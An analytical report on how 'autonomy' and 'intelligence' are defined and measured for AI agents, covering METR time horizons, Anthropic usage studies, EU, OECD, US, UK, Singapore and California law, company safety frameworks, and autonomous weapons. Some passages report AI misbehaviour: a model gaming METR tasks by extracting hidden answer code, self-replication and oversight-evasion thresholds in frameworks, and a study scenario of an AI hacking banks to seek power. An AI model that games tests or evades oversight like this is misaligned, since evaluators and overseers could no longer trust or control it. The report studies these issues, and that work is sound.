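*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) uses three properties where the CNAS primer uses two: autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). Aguirre considers systems with only one of these the least troublesome, and systems with two more useful but riskier. Aguirre argues that nobody should build a system with all three at or above the level of the best human experts until there is a way to guarantee that people can control it. This guarantee would consist of a numerical estimate of the probability of failure and a reason to believe it. Ideally, it would include a mathematical proof of some property, such as that people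 can always shut the system down.

Treating generality separately is useful because the CNAS definition gives a low score to both a brilliant specialist and a mediocre generalist, which a regulator may want to treat very differently. Aguirre's definitions are less careful elsewhere. The essay counts "long-range flexible planning" as part of autonomy, although planning is largely a matter of choosing well. It also describes intelligence as the ability to plan and *execute* activities, but execution depends partly on permissions and equipment. The difference matters for Aguirre's proposal. People can withhold permissions from a finished system, but the ability to plan is part of the system itself, so anyone who wants to prevent it has to act during development. Aguirre wants to stop development because people might not be able to control such a system once it existed, which is the same worry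 as a system having freedom that nobody granted.

Bengio and colleagues would withhold goals from an AI as well as freedom to act. Their proposed "Scientist AI" has two parts. A world model produces theories that explain the available observations and estimates how likely each theory is. An inference machine then uses the theories to answer each question with a probability. For example, if asked whether a drug will lower blood pressure, it might answer 0.8. Each question has only one correct answer given the theories and the data, so an ideal version could not choose an answer for its effect on people.

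Forecasts can still change what they predict, as when an election forecast affects how people vote. Bengio and colleagues therefore suggest asking the system what would happen in a world where it didn't exist or had no influence. They also expect more computing power to make the system safer by bringing its answers closer to the correct ones. Real systems would only approximate the correct answers, and the proposal includes further safeguards against the resulting errors.

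The CNAS definition of intelligence refers to a system's goals, but a Scientist AI would have none. It could still work out the best course of action for a goal someone else supplied. That is enough to count as intelligent under the amended definition, in which the tester states the goal.

All the proposals share the weakness that an adviser is easy to turn into an agent. In Karnofsky's scheme, a programmer only has to replace the instruction to summarize with an instruction to execute. Someone could connect Drexler's services in a loop. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a user could keep asking a Scientist AI what an agent would do to reach some goal, have other software do it, and report the results back. The adviser might even recommend the change. *Tools want to become agents* describes an owner asking a tool for the plan that makes the best use of the owner's resources. The AI is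 one of those resources, and perhaps the most effective, so the best plan may be to let it act. The owner could refuse, but would be turning down what looked like the best available advice.

*LLMs as a planning overhang* also raises the concern that later agents could use the abilities of good planners built without autonomy. If people are going to build agents anyway, it might be safer to develop them early and slow down work on planners, so that agents arrive before too much unused planning ability builds up. This argument is much weaker now that AI agents run on the same models that answer questions, because the planning ability is already in use.

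The Scientist AI could be useful even if others build agents. Bengio and colleagues want it to serve as a guardrail that estimates the probability that an agent's next action will cause harm and blocks the action if the probability is too high. The supervisor in the server example has the same job, but software might do it quickly enough to keep up with the agent. Bengio and colleagues think the guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it checks. It would need a great deal of intelligence but very little autonomy, because it only has to be free to block actions.

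## How much freedom capable AI agents are given

A test of what an AI agent can do doesn't necessarily show how freely it works, because people may not give agents freedom in proportion to their ability. To find out whether they do, we need two kinds of measurement. Evaluators test how much agents can do without help, and companies that sell agents record how much customers let the agents do. The results are easy to confuse because both are often given in minutes and hours.

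### The length of task an agent can finish

One of the most widely cited tests comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that METR expects it to complete half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. METR hires skilled professionals to do most of the tasks, which are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as a two-hour task. A model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to its successes and failures. The curve can be written as

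p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the time horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. With a horizon of 8 hours and β = 1, for example, a model would succeed at 80 percent of two-hour tasks and 20 percent of 32-hour tasks.

Even when the overall chance of success is 50 percent, it can vary widely between tasks of the same length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

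Horizons have grown quickly. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. In January, Cotra, who works at METR, predicted that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, and by March thought this much too cautious. But the Opus 4.6 estimate has a wide 95 percent confidence interval, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test has few very long tasks and the model can already do most of the tasks in it. METR considers any estimate above 16 hours on these tasks unreliable.

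When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating gives 71 hours, and counting them as successes gives more than 270. METR doesn't regard any of these figures as robust. The estimate of the model's ability depends heavily on which actions are allowed. Finding an answer key takes some skill, but it doesn't show that the model could do the job where no answer key exists.

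In November, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also warns that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), progress on coding remained exponential, but models were weaker on tasks where success depends on judgment. When METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful.

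The size of an increase in the time horizon can also mislead. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are about as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

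The time horizon measures self-sufficiency, because the model has to finish each task without help. It doesn't measure how much freedom the model is given. METR gives the models tools and lets them work in a test environment where mistakes have no real consequences, so the scores differ mainly because of the models' abilities. If a bank bans an agent from its servers, the agent's time horizon stays the same. The horizon also differs from the time an agent spends working, since agents are, according to METR, usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

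### How long people let agents work

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how much freedom people give AI agents. Anthropic used records from its programming agent, Claude Code, which let it follow whole sessions. It also sampled 998,481 tool calls (single actions such as running a command or sending a message) made by agents that its customers had built on its models.

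Anthropic measured how long Claude Code worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by its user. Half of these turns lasted less than about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeded, rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. It then fell somewhat, perhaps because the number of users doubled and people returned from their holidays to more routine work.

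The length rose smoothly rather than jumping whenever Anthropic released a better model, which suggests that better models were not the only cause. Users may also have been becoming more trusting or attempting larger projects, or the product itself may have been improving. Within Anthropic, however, ability and freedom did seem to rise together. Between August and December, Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

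Anthropic concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. It contrasts METR's estimate that Opus 4.5 can do tasks that take a person nearly 5 hours with its own figure of about 42 minutes for the longest turns, but warns that the two aren't directly comparable. The contrast is weaker than it looks. If an agent works five times as fast as a person, it finishes a five-hour task in one hour, and the apparent sevenfold gap shrinks to less than one and a half times. METR's figure also allows the model to fail half the time. As the server repair example showed, an owner may need much better odds before it makes sense to leave an agent alone, so some of the overhang may be reasonable caution.

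### Approving less and interrupting more

By default, Claude Code asks its user to approve each action, but users can switch this off. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20 percent of their sessions, and this rose to over 40 percent by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for people with around 10 sessions. They seem to be moving from approving each action to monitoring the agent and stepping in when needed.

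Anthropic interprets this as users gradually coming to trust the agent while actively monitoring it. But approving every command is tedious, and a user who turned off approvals out of boredom would look the same in the data as one who had carefully checked the agent's work for months. The most experienced users are also unusual. The approval data cover only people who signed up after mid-September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February was averaging about five a day. People who distrusted the agent had probably stopped using it by then.

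Interruptions are ambiguous too. In about a third of them, the user supplied missing technical information or corrected the agent, but 17 percent happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and another 7 percent because the user already had enough help to continue alone. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they take on harder projects. A high rate of interruption doesn't show that people are watching the rest of the time.

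The agent also limits its own freedom by stopping to ask questions. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. In 35 percent of its stops, it offered the user a choice between approaches. In nearly a quarter, it needed a person to let it go further, either by supplying missing passwords or access (12 percent) or by giving approval (11 percent).

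People were involved in 87 percent of the tool calls that customers' agents made on the simplest tasks, but only 67 percent of those on complex tasks, such as writing a compiler. A complex task can involve hundreds of steps, and few people will approve them all.

Anthropic had Claude rate the autonomy and risk of these actions from 1 to 10. Agents that checked whether computer systems were running properly averaged 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk. Agents that moved containers of reactive chemicals in laboratories averaged 2.9 for autonomy and 4.8 for risk. Since all of these agents ran on one company's models, much of the difference in freedom probably came from the job and the people who set it up. But higher risk didn't always come with lower autonomy. Some agents that traded cryptocurrency scored 7.7 for autonomy, although Anthropic couldn't tell whether the trades were real.

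73 percent of the tool calls seemed to have a person in the loop, and only 0.8 percent seemed irreversible. The 73 percent figure is probably too high, because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. But it would also miss any later review by a customer's staff, which Anthropic can't see.

The study covers only Anthropic's models, and Anthropic makes money when people use agents more. Anthropic also advises governments not to require human approval of every action, a rule that would make its product slower to use. Its financial interest doesn't make the figures wrong, and Anthropic lists many of their weaknesses itself, but outsiders can't examine the private sessions they are based on.

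### Who makes the decisions

Anthropic's June 2026 follow-up, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise*, covered about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. It divided decisions into planning (what to do and what counts as finished) and execution (which files to change and what code to write). On average, people made about 70 percent of the planning decisions but only 20 percent of the execution decisions, so users typically give the agent much more freedom over how to do the work than over what to do.

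The agent also did more work between instructions for expert users. A typical instruction from a novice led to about 5 actions, while one from an expert in the subject led to about 12. Part of this gap exists because experts do different work. When Anthropic compared similar tasks and users, each step up its five-point scale of expertise added about 9 percent more actions. Four steps therefore add about 41 percent (1.09⁴ − 1), much less than the raw difference. Experts also give more precise directions, so a long chain of actions may reflect clearer orders rather than more discretion.

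Both of Anthropic's analyses of Claude Code cover interactive sessions, in which a person is available to give instructions. According to the June study, non-interactive use is a substantial share of activity. People have less opportunity to steer the agent during such use, so the results probably understate how much freedom it has overall.

OpenAI has published figures on how often agents finish its researchers' tasks without human intervention. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* reports that between March and October 2026, the share rose from 23 to 46 percent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of the time at writing software to run models for users. Work that looked finished could still contain mistakes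 that took people a lot of effort to correct.

These rates are lower than METR's horizons would suggest. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data inside OpenAI and Google that the test results badly exaggerate what agents can do in real work. METR partly agrees, warning that its tasks are much cleaner than most jobs and that agents do worse on messy ones. But OpenAI's figures reflect people's choices as well as the agent's ability. If an impatient researcher takes over a task that the agent would have finished, the task doesn't count as completed without intervention. It is therefore hard to observe an agent's self-sufficiency in a workplace unless people give it enough freedom.

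Human researchers have stayed in charge at Anthropic even as its AI models have become more capable. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR spent 11 weeks investigating the company's research and reported in November that Anthropic's staff were using models stronger than any it had released. Those who used the strongest one estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. Researchers still used the models largely as assistants, but METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role.

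### Measuring freedom directly

In *Defining AI Agents*, a survey of how researchers define and test agents, Lassiter and Bent (2026) write that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, which measure ability instead. This is their judgment of the field, since they give no count and their one example, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's levels of autonomy, is a classification rather than a test. Lassiter and Bent favor the approach of Feng and colleagues, who base an agent's level of autonomy on its user's role. They conclude that evaluations should measure how much involvement an agent requests from its user.

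Lassiter and Bent also list the human intervention rate, which is the share of tasks in which a supervisor steps in. The rate is zero for an agent that never needs help, but also for one that nobody watches, so it is informative only if the evaluator also reports who was watching and what they could stop.

A more direct method is to inspect the software around the model. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, by Stein, Cihon and colleagues, proposes scoring the code that runs an agent by the impact the agent can have and the oversight it is under. Without running the agent, an inspector could check, for example, whether the program pauses for approval before it sends a payment. This comes closest to measuring the freedom an agent is given, although an inspector can't tell from the code whether the person approving the requests reads them.

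### Who people hold responsible

How much freedom an agent has also affects whom people hold responsible when it does harm. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026), British and American participants read stories about an AI system that hacked bank accounts. They rated from 0 to 100 how much the AI and its user had each caused the losses, and how much blame each deserved.

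In one experiment, about 160 participants each read one of three versions of a scenario about an AI. In the low-autonomy version, the user told the AI to make money by hacking banks. In the medium version, the user asked it only to make money, and it chose to hack banks. In the high version, it decided by itself to seek power and hacked banks to fund this. The AI could hack banks in all three versions, so they differed in who chose the goal and the means.

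| AI's autonomy | Cause: AI | Cause: user | Blame: AI | Blame: user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 62 | 82 | 47 | 87 |
| Medium | 80 | 51 | 74 | 50 |
| High | 78 | 48 | 73 | 49 |

Participants held the AI more responsible than the user once the AI chose the means. Letting it choose the goal as well made no significant difference. But the user ordered a crime in the low version and made an innocent request in the medium version. That alone could explain why the user's responsibility ratings fell, but it explains less well why the AI's rose, since the AI committed the same crime both times.

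When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that an AI ordered a person to hack the banks, participants rated the person above 80 as a cause, compared with 62 for an AI that had obeyed the same order. The researchers suggest that people see a human as freer to refuse. When the story also included the AI's developer, participants assigned less responsibility to the user but about as much to the AI.

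In the last experiment, Carro and Lagnado split the AI into a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, participants rated the tool higher as a cause (78) than the language model (69) or the user (25).

The experiments show how people react to brief fictional stories about one kind of crime, not who should be liable or how a court would rule. But they suggest that delegation carries a risk, because people may put less blame on a user who gives an agent a vague goal and lets it choose the steps than on one who spells out every step. The first user may then have less reason to supervise the agent.

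## How laws and company safety frameworks use the two terms

Courts follow laws when deciding who pays for harm an AI system causes, and most AI laws start by defining "AI system". Many of these definitions mention autonomy. Some lawmakers use the word to mean the freedom people grant a system, some use it to mean the system's ability to manage without help, and many mix the two. A few official texts refer to decision quality instead. AI companies also use "autonomy" in their safety frameworks, usually for an ability they consider dangerous.

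### How Europe dropped "intelligent"

The EU initially used both terms. The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence for Europe* (2018) defined AI as systems that "display intelligent behaviour" by analyzing their surroundings and taking actions, "with some degree of autonomy", to achieve specific goals. The Commission explained neither phrase. Its examples included search engines, voice assistants and drones, so "some degree" had to cover both software that responds to questions and aircraft.

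The Commission also appointed a group of outside experts, the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which preferred a definition based on decision quality. In *A definition of AI* (2018), the group called intelligence a vague concept and wrote that AI researchers mostly use "rationality" instead, meaning the ability to choose the best action for a goal, given certain criteria and the available resources. This is nearly the same as the CNAS definition of intelligence. The group's example was a cleaning robot that photographs the floor, works out whether it is dirty, and either starts the vacuum or stays still.

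The experts dropped autonomy from their definition but kept it in their explanation. They wrote that people give AI systems their goals, but that some systems have "more freedom to decide which path to take". The 2019 version, reproduced in Inria Learning Lab's *What is the definition of AI*, still describes systems as "deciding the best action(s) to take to achieve the given goal".

That wording suits a textbook better than a law. Regulators worry at least as much about systems that choose badly as about those that choose well. If a law covered only systems that choose the best action, the maker of a hiring program that kept rejecting the best candidates could argue that the program wasn't AI.

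The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, avoids this problem. Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" that may adapt after deployment. The system has explicit or implicit objectives and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The definition drops the words "intelligent" and "best" and uses "infers" instead. It doesn't specify how well a system must infer, so one that infers badly is still an AI system.

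### What the AI Act means by autonomy

Recital 12 of the AI Act, which explains the Act's purposes but isn't itself a rule, describes autonomy in a little more detail, as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement" together with "capabilities to operate without human intervention". The definition combines two ideas, since "independence" sounds like granted freedom and "capabilities" sounds like self-sufficiency.

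The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) require very little autonomy, excluding only systems that people operate entirely by hand. A system qualifies even if somebody has to type in every input, as long as that person doesn't specify the exact output. A chatbot that only answers questions therefore meets the autonomy requirement. The Commission published the guidelines on February 6, 2025, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission publishes its ‘guidelines’ for defining ‘artificial intelligence systems’*, and formally adopted them that July.

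The Commission also writes that autonomy and inference "go hand in hand", because a system's ability to infer is key to its autonomy. This makes autonomy depend on something close to intelligence, whereas the CNAS primer treats autonomy and intelligence as separate.

Almost every system passes the test for autonomy, so the Commission relies mostly on the test for inference to exclude systems. It excludes ordinary spreadsheets, databases that sort customers by purchase, and a forecast that tomorrow's temperature will equal last week's average. It also excludes some systems that use machine learning to speed up established methods, such as one that predicts network traffic and allocates a satellite's bandwidth. It concedes that such systems can infer, but considers them no more than basic data processing. It treats many years of use as one sign that a system belongs in this category.

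Surprisingly, the Commission's guidelines exclude a chess program that looks ahead through possible moves and scores the resulting positions with handwritten rules. They class it as an example of "classical heuristics", which don't learn from data. Yet the same guidelines list search among the techniques that make something AI, and they include early medical expert systems, which also relied on human-encoded knowledge. AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself, would probably qualify, but a handwritten program could beat every human player and still fall outside the definition. Whether a system counts as AI depends mostly on how engineers built it, and hardly at all on how well it chooses actions or how much it is allowed to do.

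The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say, so a company that disagrees can argue its case in court. The Commission also warns against applying the definition mechanically.

Elsewhere in the AI Act, "level of autonomy" has more consequences and a less consistent meaning. Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk systems to match their risks, level of autonomy and context of use. There the phrase most naturally means how much freedom a system is given, since a system that acts without approval needs different supervision from one that only advises. But Annex XIII, which lists criteria for deciding which general-purpose models pose a systemic risk, includes the level of autonomy among a model's capabilities. A model has no permissions until somebody deploys it, so autonomy in the annex must mean an ability.

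The 2026 amendments left this unresolved. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) rewrites the AI Act's definition of "safety component" and adds two categories of company size, but leaves the other definitions, including Article 3(1), unchanged. According to the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the old definition of a safety component risked putting too many systems in the high-risk class. The new one depends mainly on whether a system's purpose is to prevent risks to health, safety or property, and whether its failure would endanger them. Software that only adds convenience or automation doesn't count unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Officials can assess these risks without settling what autonomy means.

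### The OECD definition and its relatives

The AI Act's wording comes largely from the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than 80 official and policy documents and found that most definitions in laws and standards derive from the OECD's. The OECD relied heavily on a textbook by Peter Norvig and Stuart Russell, the same Russell who proposed judging programs by what their machines can run. The official definitions of AI are therefore closely related to the goal-based definition of intelligence.

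In 2019, the OECD wrote that AI systems "are designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". In 2023 it changed this to say that different systems vary in their autonomy and in their adaptiveness after deployment. The OECD explained that readers might have misread the old phrase as describing a single system whose autonomy changes over time. The EU kept the old phrase, and its drafters may not have intended that reading either, but it fits AI agents rather well because a company can change an agent's permissions from day to day.

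The OECD's 2024 explanatory memorandum describes autonomy as the degree to which a system can learn or act without human involvement, after people have delegated autonomy to it and automated the process. This definition is more careful than Recital 12 because it mentions the people who delegate autonomy, but it is also a mixture, since it combines learning with acting. Either can occur without the other, as when a program learns from old records without being free to change anything, or a land mine is free to act but learns nothing.

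The main statutory definition of AI in the United States is in section 9401 of title 15 of the US Code and dates from a law that Congress enacted at the start of 2021. Congress copied the OECD's 2019 sentence about a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for "human-defined objectives", but left out the sentence about autonomy. It added that such systems use inference to "formulate options for information or action". The definition describes what a decision-maker does, but doesn't require that the decisions be good or that the system be free to act on them. The phrase "human-defined" is a weakness. The program in the boat-racing game pursued a score that people had given it, but a later system might pursue a goal that nobody defined, and the definition, read literally, would not cover that system. The OECD removed "human-defined" in 2023.

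The British government's 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, described AI by two characteristics, adaptivity and autonomy, and connected each with a legal problem. Adaptivity means that systems learn from data and find patterns people can't easily see, so their results may be hard to explain. Autonomy means that some systems make decisions without a person's express intent or ongoing control, so it may be hard to say who is responsible.

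The British pairing of adaptivity and autonomy is the official one most like the CNAS primer's, though adaptivity is closer to Wang's and Chollet's definitions of intelligence than to the primer's. The British definition of autonomy also covers both actions that nobody expressly intended and actions beyond ongoing control, which can occur separately. For example, a chess program can make a move that nobody expressly intended while its programmer watches every turn, and a missile that its crew can't recall may still do exactly what they intended.

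*Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, announced the world's first comprehensive guide for companies that deploy AI agents. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which wrote the framework, treats autonomy as one of several factors that determine an agent's risk, including the scope of the actions the agent can take and whether people can reverse them. IMDA advises companies to limit these risks before deployment.

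That advice is mainly about the freedom an agent is granted. IMDA uses "level of autonomy" for only one factor, but the scope and reversibility of an agent's actions are also dimensions of its freedom. A company that followed the advice would have to ask what its agent may do as well as how capable it is. Compliance is voluntary, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* adds that organizations remain legally accountable for their agents. According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), an update in May covered agents that work together, agents from outside suppliers, and automation bias, which is people's tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

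The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* uses "AI agent" for a system that acts with a degree of autonomy, and "agentic AI" generally for several coordinated agents that pursue complex goals over long periods with minimal supervision. The distinction therefore depends on the number of agents, how difficult their work is, how long they run and how closely they are supervised. Because it combines these properties, a single agent left unsupervised for a week with a bank's passwords might not count as agentic AI, while a dozen closely supervised agents planning a conference might nearly qualify. The OECD suggests that future classifications separate autonomy from adaptiveness, field of use and scale of impact, which would avoid some of the confusion caused by combining different properties in one term.

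### The defense that California abolished

California's AB 316, which took effect on January 1, 2026, refers to autonomy without defining it. The law bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

Under AB 316, a company sued because its agent deleted a customer's records can't argue in its defense that the agent decided to do this on its own. It can still argue that a disk failure had already destroyed the records, that no reasonable company could have foreseen the deletion, or that somebody else shares the fault. The customer still has to prove whatever the law normally requires, such as carelessness. AB 316 doesn't make companies automatically liable for everything their AI systems do.

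The defense fails whichever sense of "autonomously" the company means, whether the agent had wide permissions, needed no help, or even formed a goal of its own. The vague wording rules out more defenses here, although vagueness usually helps the party trying to avoid a rule.

The law also addresses the risk seen in Carro and Lagnado's experiments, where participants blamed a user less once the AI had chosen the means. It may not remove that risk entirely. Jurors can't accept as a defense that the machine was the real culprit, but those who feel that it was may be more willing to believe that the company could not have foreseen the harm.

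### Autonomy as a dangerous ability

AI companies have used the word "autonomy" differently. In December 2023, OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, a set of rules for handling severe risks from its models. It tracked four categories of risk, including "model autonomy", which it graded from low to critical. A model at the medium level might complete short, economically useful tasks with common tools. At the high level, it could carry out new and open-ended machine learning work on a company's real code. At the critical level, it could survive and copy itself on the internet with minimal instruction, or do AI research on its own.

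All of these are abilities, and most are forms of self-sufficiency. In January 2025, OpenAI rated o3-mini as its first model to reach medium for autonomy because it had become better at coding and research engineering, not because anyone had given it new permissions. The rating applied even when a customer used o3-mini only to correct spelling, which gave the model almost no freedom to act.

OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025. The revised framework tracks "AI self-improvement" instead, and a model reaches the high threshold if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant would. OpenAI moved two other parts of the old category, "long-range autonomy" and "autonomous replication and adaptation", to a list of risks that it studies without applying the same formal thresholds. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a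 long series of actions, such as those in a cyberattack, without a person directing them.

Anthropic made a similar change. Its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy called for stricter safeguards once a model showed "low-level autonomous capabilities". An October 2024 revision replaced this with a threshold for AI research and development, and added an earlier checkpoint for models that could do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Like METR's time horizon, the checkpoint is defined by how long tasks take a person, so it also measures self-sufficiency. One threshold in a March 2025 version was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic.

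Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 had a category called "autonomy". A model reached the category's threshold if it could acquire resources and use them to run additional copies of itself on rented computers. The February 2025 version dropped this category and introduced levels of "instrumental reasoning", which concern whether a model understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough to undermine human control. This comes closer to the problem of a model gaining freedom that nobody granted it.

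All three companies replaced a broad autonomy category with narrower ones within about six months. The new names are better because an official can understand what a company fears from "AI self-improvement" but not from "model autonomy", which is too vague.

The companies have a good reason to test abilities instead of permissions. A developer has to decide whether to release a model before knowing what customers will let it do, and anyone who steals the model won't respect its permissions. But a developer's pre-release rating can't show whether a particular customer has given the model too much freedom.

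### One model in two jobs

Suppose a company uses a model to answer its employees' questions about billing. Six months later, it lets the same model run for ten hours a night, with access to customer accounts and permission to issue refunds and send emails. The model is no more intelligent than before, but its autonomy has increased on nearly every dimension. The table shows how this change would matter under each text.

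| Text | What it mainly describes | Effect of the change |
|---|---|---|
| EU expert group, 2019 | Decision quality | None |
| AI Act, Article 3(1) | Mixture | None, since it was already an AI system |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Granted freedom | Stronger oversight, but only for high-risk uses |
| OECD memorandum, 2024 | Mixture | A higher level of autonomy, with no legal effect |
| US Code, 15 U.S.C. 9401 | Making decisions, good or bad | None |
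| UK white paper, 2023 | Mixture | A warning that responsibility may be unclear |
| Singapore's framework, 2026 | Granted freedom | A new assessment and new limits, both voluntary |
| California's AB 316 | Autonomy in any sense | None, though a lawsuit becomes more likely |
| Company frameworks | Dangerous abilities | Usually none, since the model is the same |

The last row depends on the distinction between models and systems. Sun and colleagues propose defining a model as trained parameters and architecture, and a system as the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. By that definition, the company has built a new system around an old model. A developer that rates models has no new model to rate, so someone else has to examine the refunds.

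In a related case, Sun and colleagues report that a Chinese court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app, of producing obscene material because parts of the system they had built around the model had elicited it. The case concerned content rather than actions, but by the same reasoning, a company that connects a harmless AI adviser to its customers' accounts would also bear responsibility.

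The Commission's guidelines distinguish between advising and acting. A program that suggests a candidate to hire makes a recommendation, but if the employer's software applies its suggestions automatically, they become decisions. Both kinds of output count under Article 3(1)'s definition of an AI system. The difference should, however, affect how people supervise the program under Article 14, which applies because the AI Act treats software that evaluates job applicants as high-risk. The billing agent would probably not be high-risk, so it could start issuing refunds overnight without triggering the supervision duty. That duty does not yet apply to hiring software either, because the 2026 amendments postponed the rules for such uses to December 2027.

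### For and against broad wording

The best argument for a broad definition is that narrow ones go out of date. LawAI's *Concepts in advanced AI governance* gives the example of American export controls in the 1990s, which applied to "high-performance computers" above 195 million theoretical operations per second. Chips improved so quickly that officials had to update the threshold six times within a decade, and the controls still became less effective. The AI Act's definition has lasted better so far. Its drafters finished it before AI agents were common, but it covers them, and legislators who reopened the law in 2026 left the definition unchanged.

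Broad wording is also hard to evade. If a law applied only to systems that act without human approval, a company could avoid it by paying someone to approve every action without review. This would not take a system outside the AI Act's definition, which requires only some degree of independence.

European privacy law shows that this worry is realistic. It gives people certain rights against decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a lender might hope to avoid the rule by having an employee sign off on a computer's credit scores. In 2023 the Court of Justice made this harder by ruling that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. The court considered how people used the score rather than who formally approved it, but the word "solely" had left the question open for years.

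Critics reply that a definition can last a long time because it is broad. The AI Act's definition needed no amendment when agents arrived because it doesn't distinguish an agent from a chatbot. *Mind the Gap* (2026) argues that agentic AI has outpaced legal frameworks around the world, and it proposes a more specific definition, in which such a system works toward a defined goal "with minimal human intervention once objectives are set". This captures what changed in the billing example. But a company could again avoid the definition by adding an "approve" button, and the definition uses "autonomous" or "autonomously" twice without explaining either.

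Vague terms also make the law harder to obey. A small firm with a forecasting program has to work out whether its methods go beyond basic data processing, and it may still be unsure after reading the Commission's 12 pages of guidance. LawAI describes a deeper risk, which it calls governance misspecification. Lawmakers choose a term because it seems to track the harm they want to prevent, and the law goes wrong if the term doesn't track that harm. "Level of autonomy" is prone to this problem because an official who takes it to mean ability may scrutinize a brilliant model that only answers questions and overlook a mediocre one with access to live accounts.

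The two sides are partly arguing about different uses of a definition. The Commission points out that the vast majority of AI systems have no obligations under the AI Act, because its duties depend mainly on how people use a system. A broad definition does little harm if it only determines which systems the law covers, but it does harm when lawmakers use the same broad word to state a duty, as in Article 14, and leave each company to decide what a "level of autonomy" is.

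Lawmakers could keep the broad definition and base the duties on the particular things an agent is free to do. For the billing agent, a rule might require that a person review any refund above a certain amount, that every account the agent opens be recorded, and that a night's work be reversible. An inspector could check all of these without deciding how autonomous the agent is. These rules would need updating as agents take on new jobs, but amending a limit on refunds is much easier than amending the definition the whole law depends on.

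## What the definitions decide about autonomous weapons

Governments have argued for more than a decade about which weapons to call autonomous. They meet in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols already cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). A new protocol would apply only to weapons that fit its definition. Depending on its wording, that definition could include missile defenses that dozens of countries already own, or exclude every weapon built so far.

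### Who picks the target

In April 2015, Scharre told the delegates that an autonomous weapon "need not be very intelligent". Scharre's statement, which CNAS published, compares such a weapon to the chess computer Deep Blue, which isn't self-aware but plays chess on its own. For Scharre, a weapon is autonomous if, once somebody has activated it, it selects and engages targets by itself. ("Engage" is the military word for attack.)

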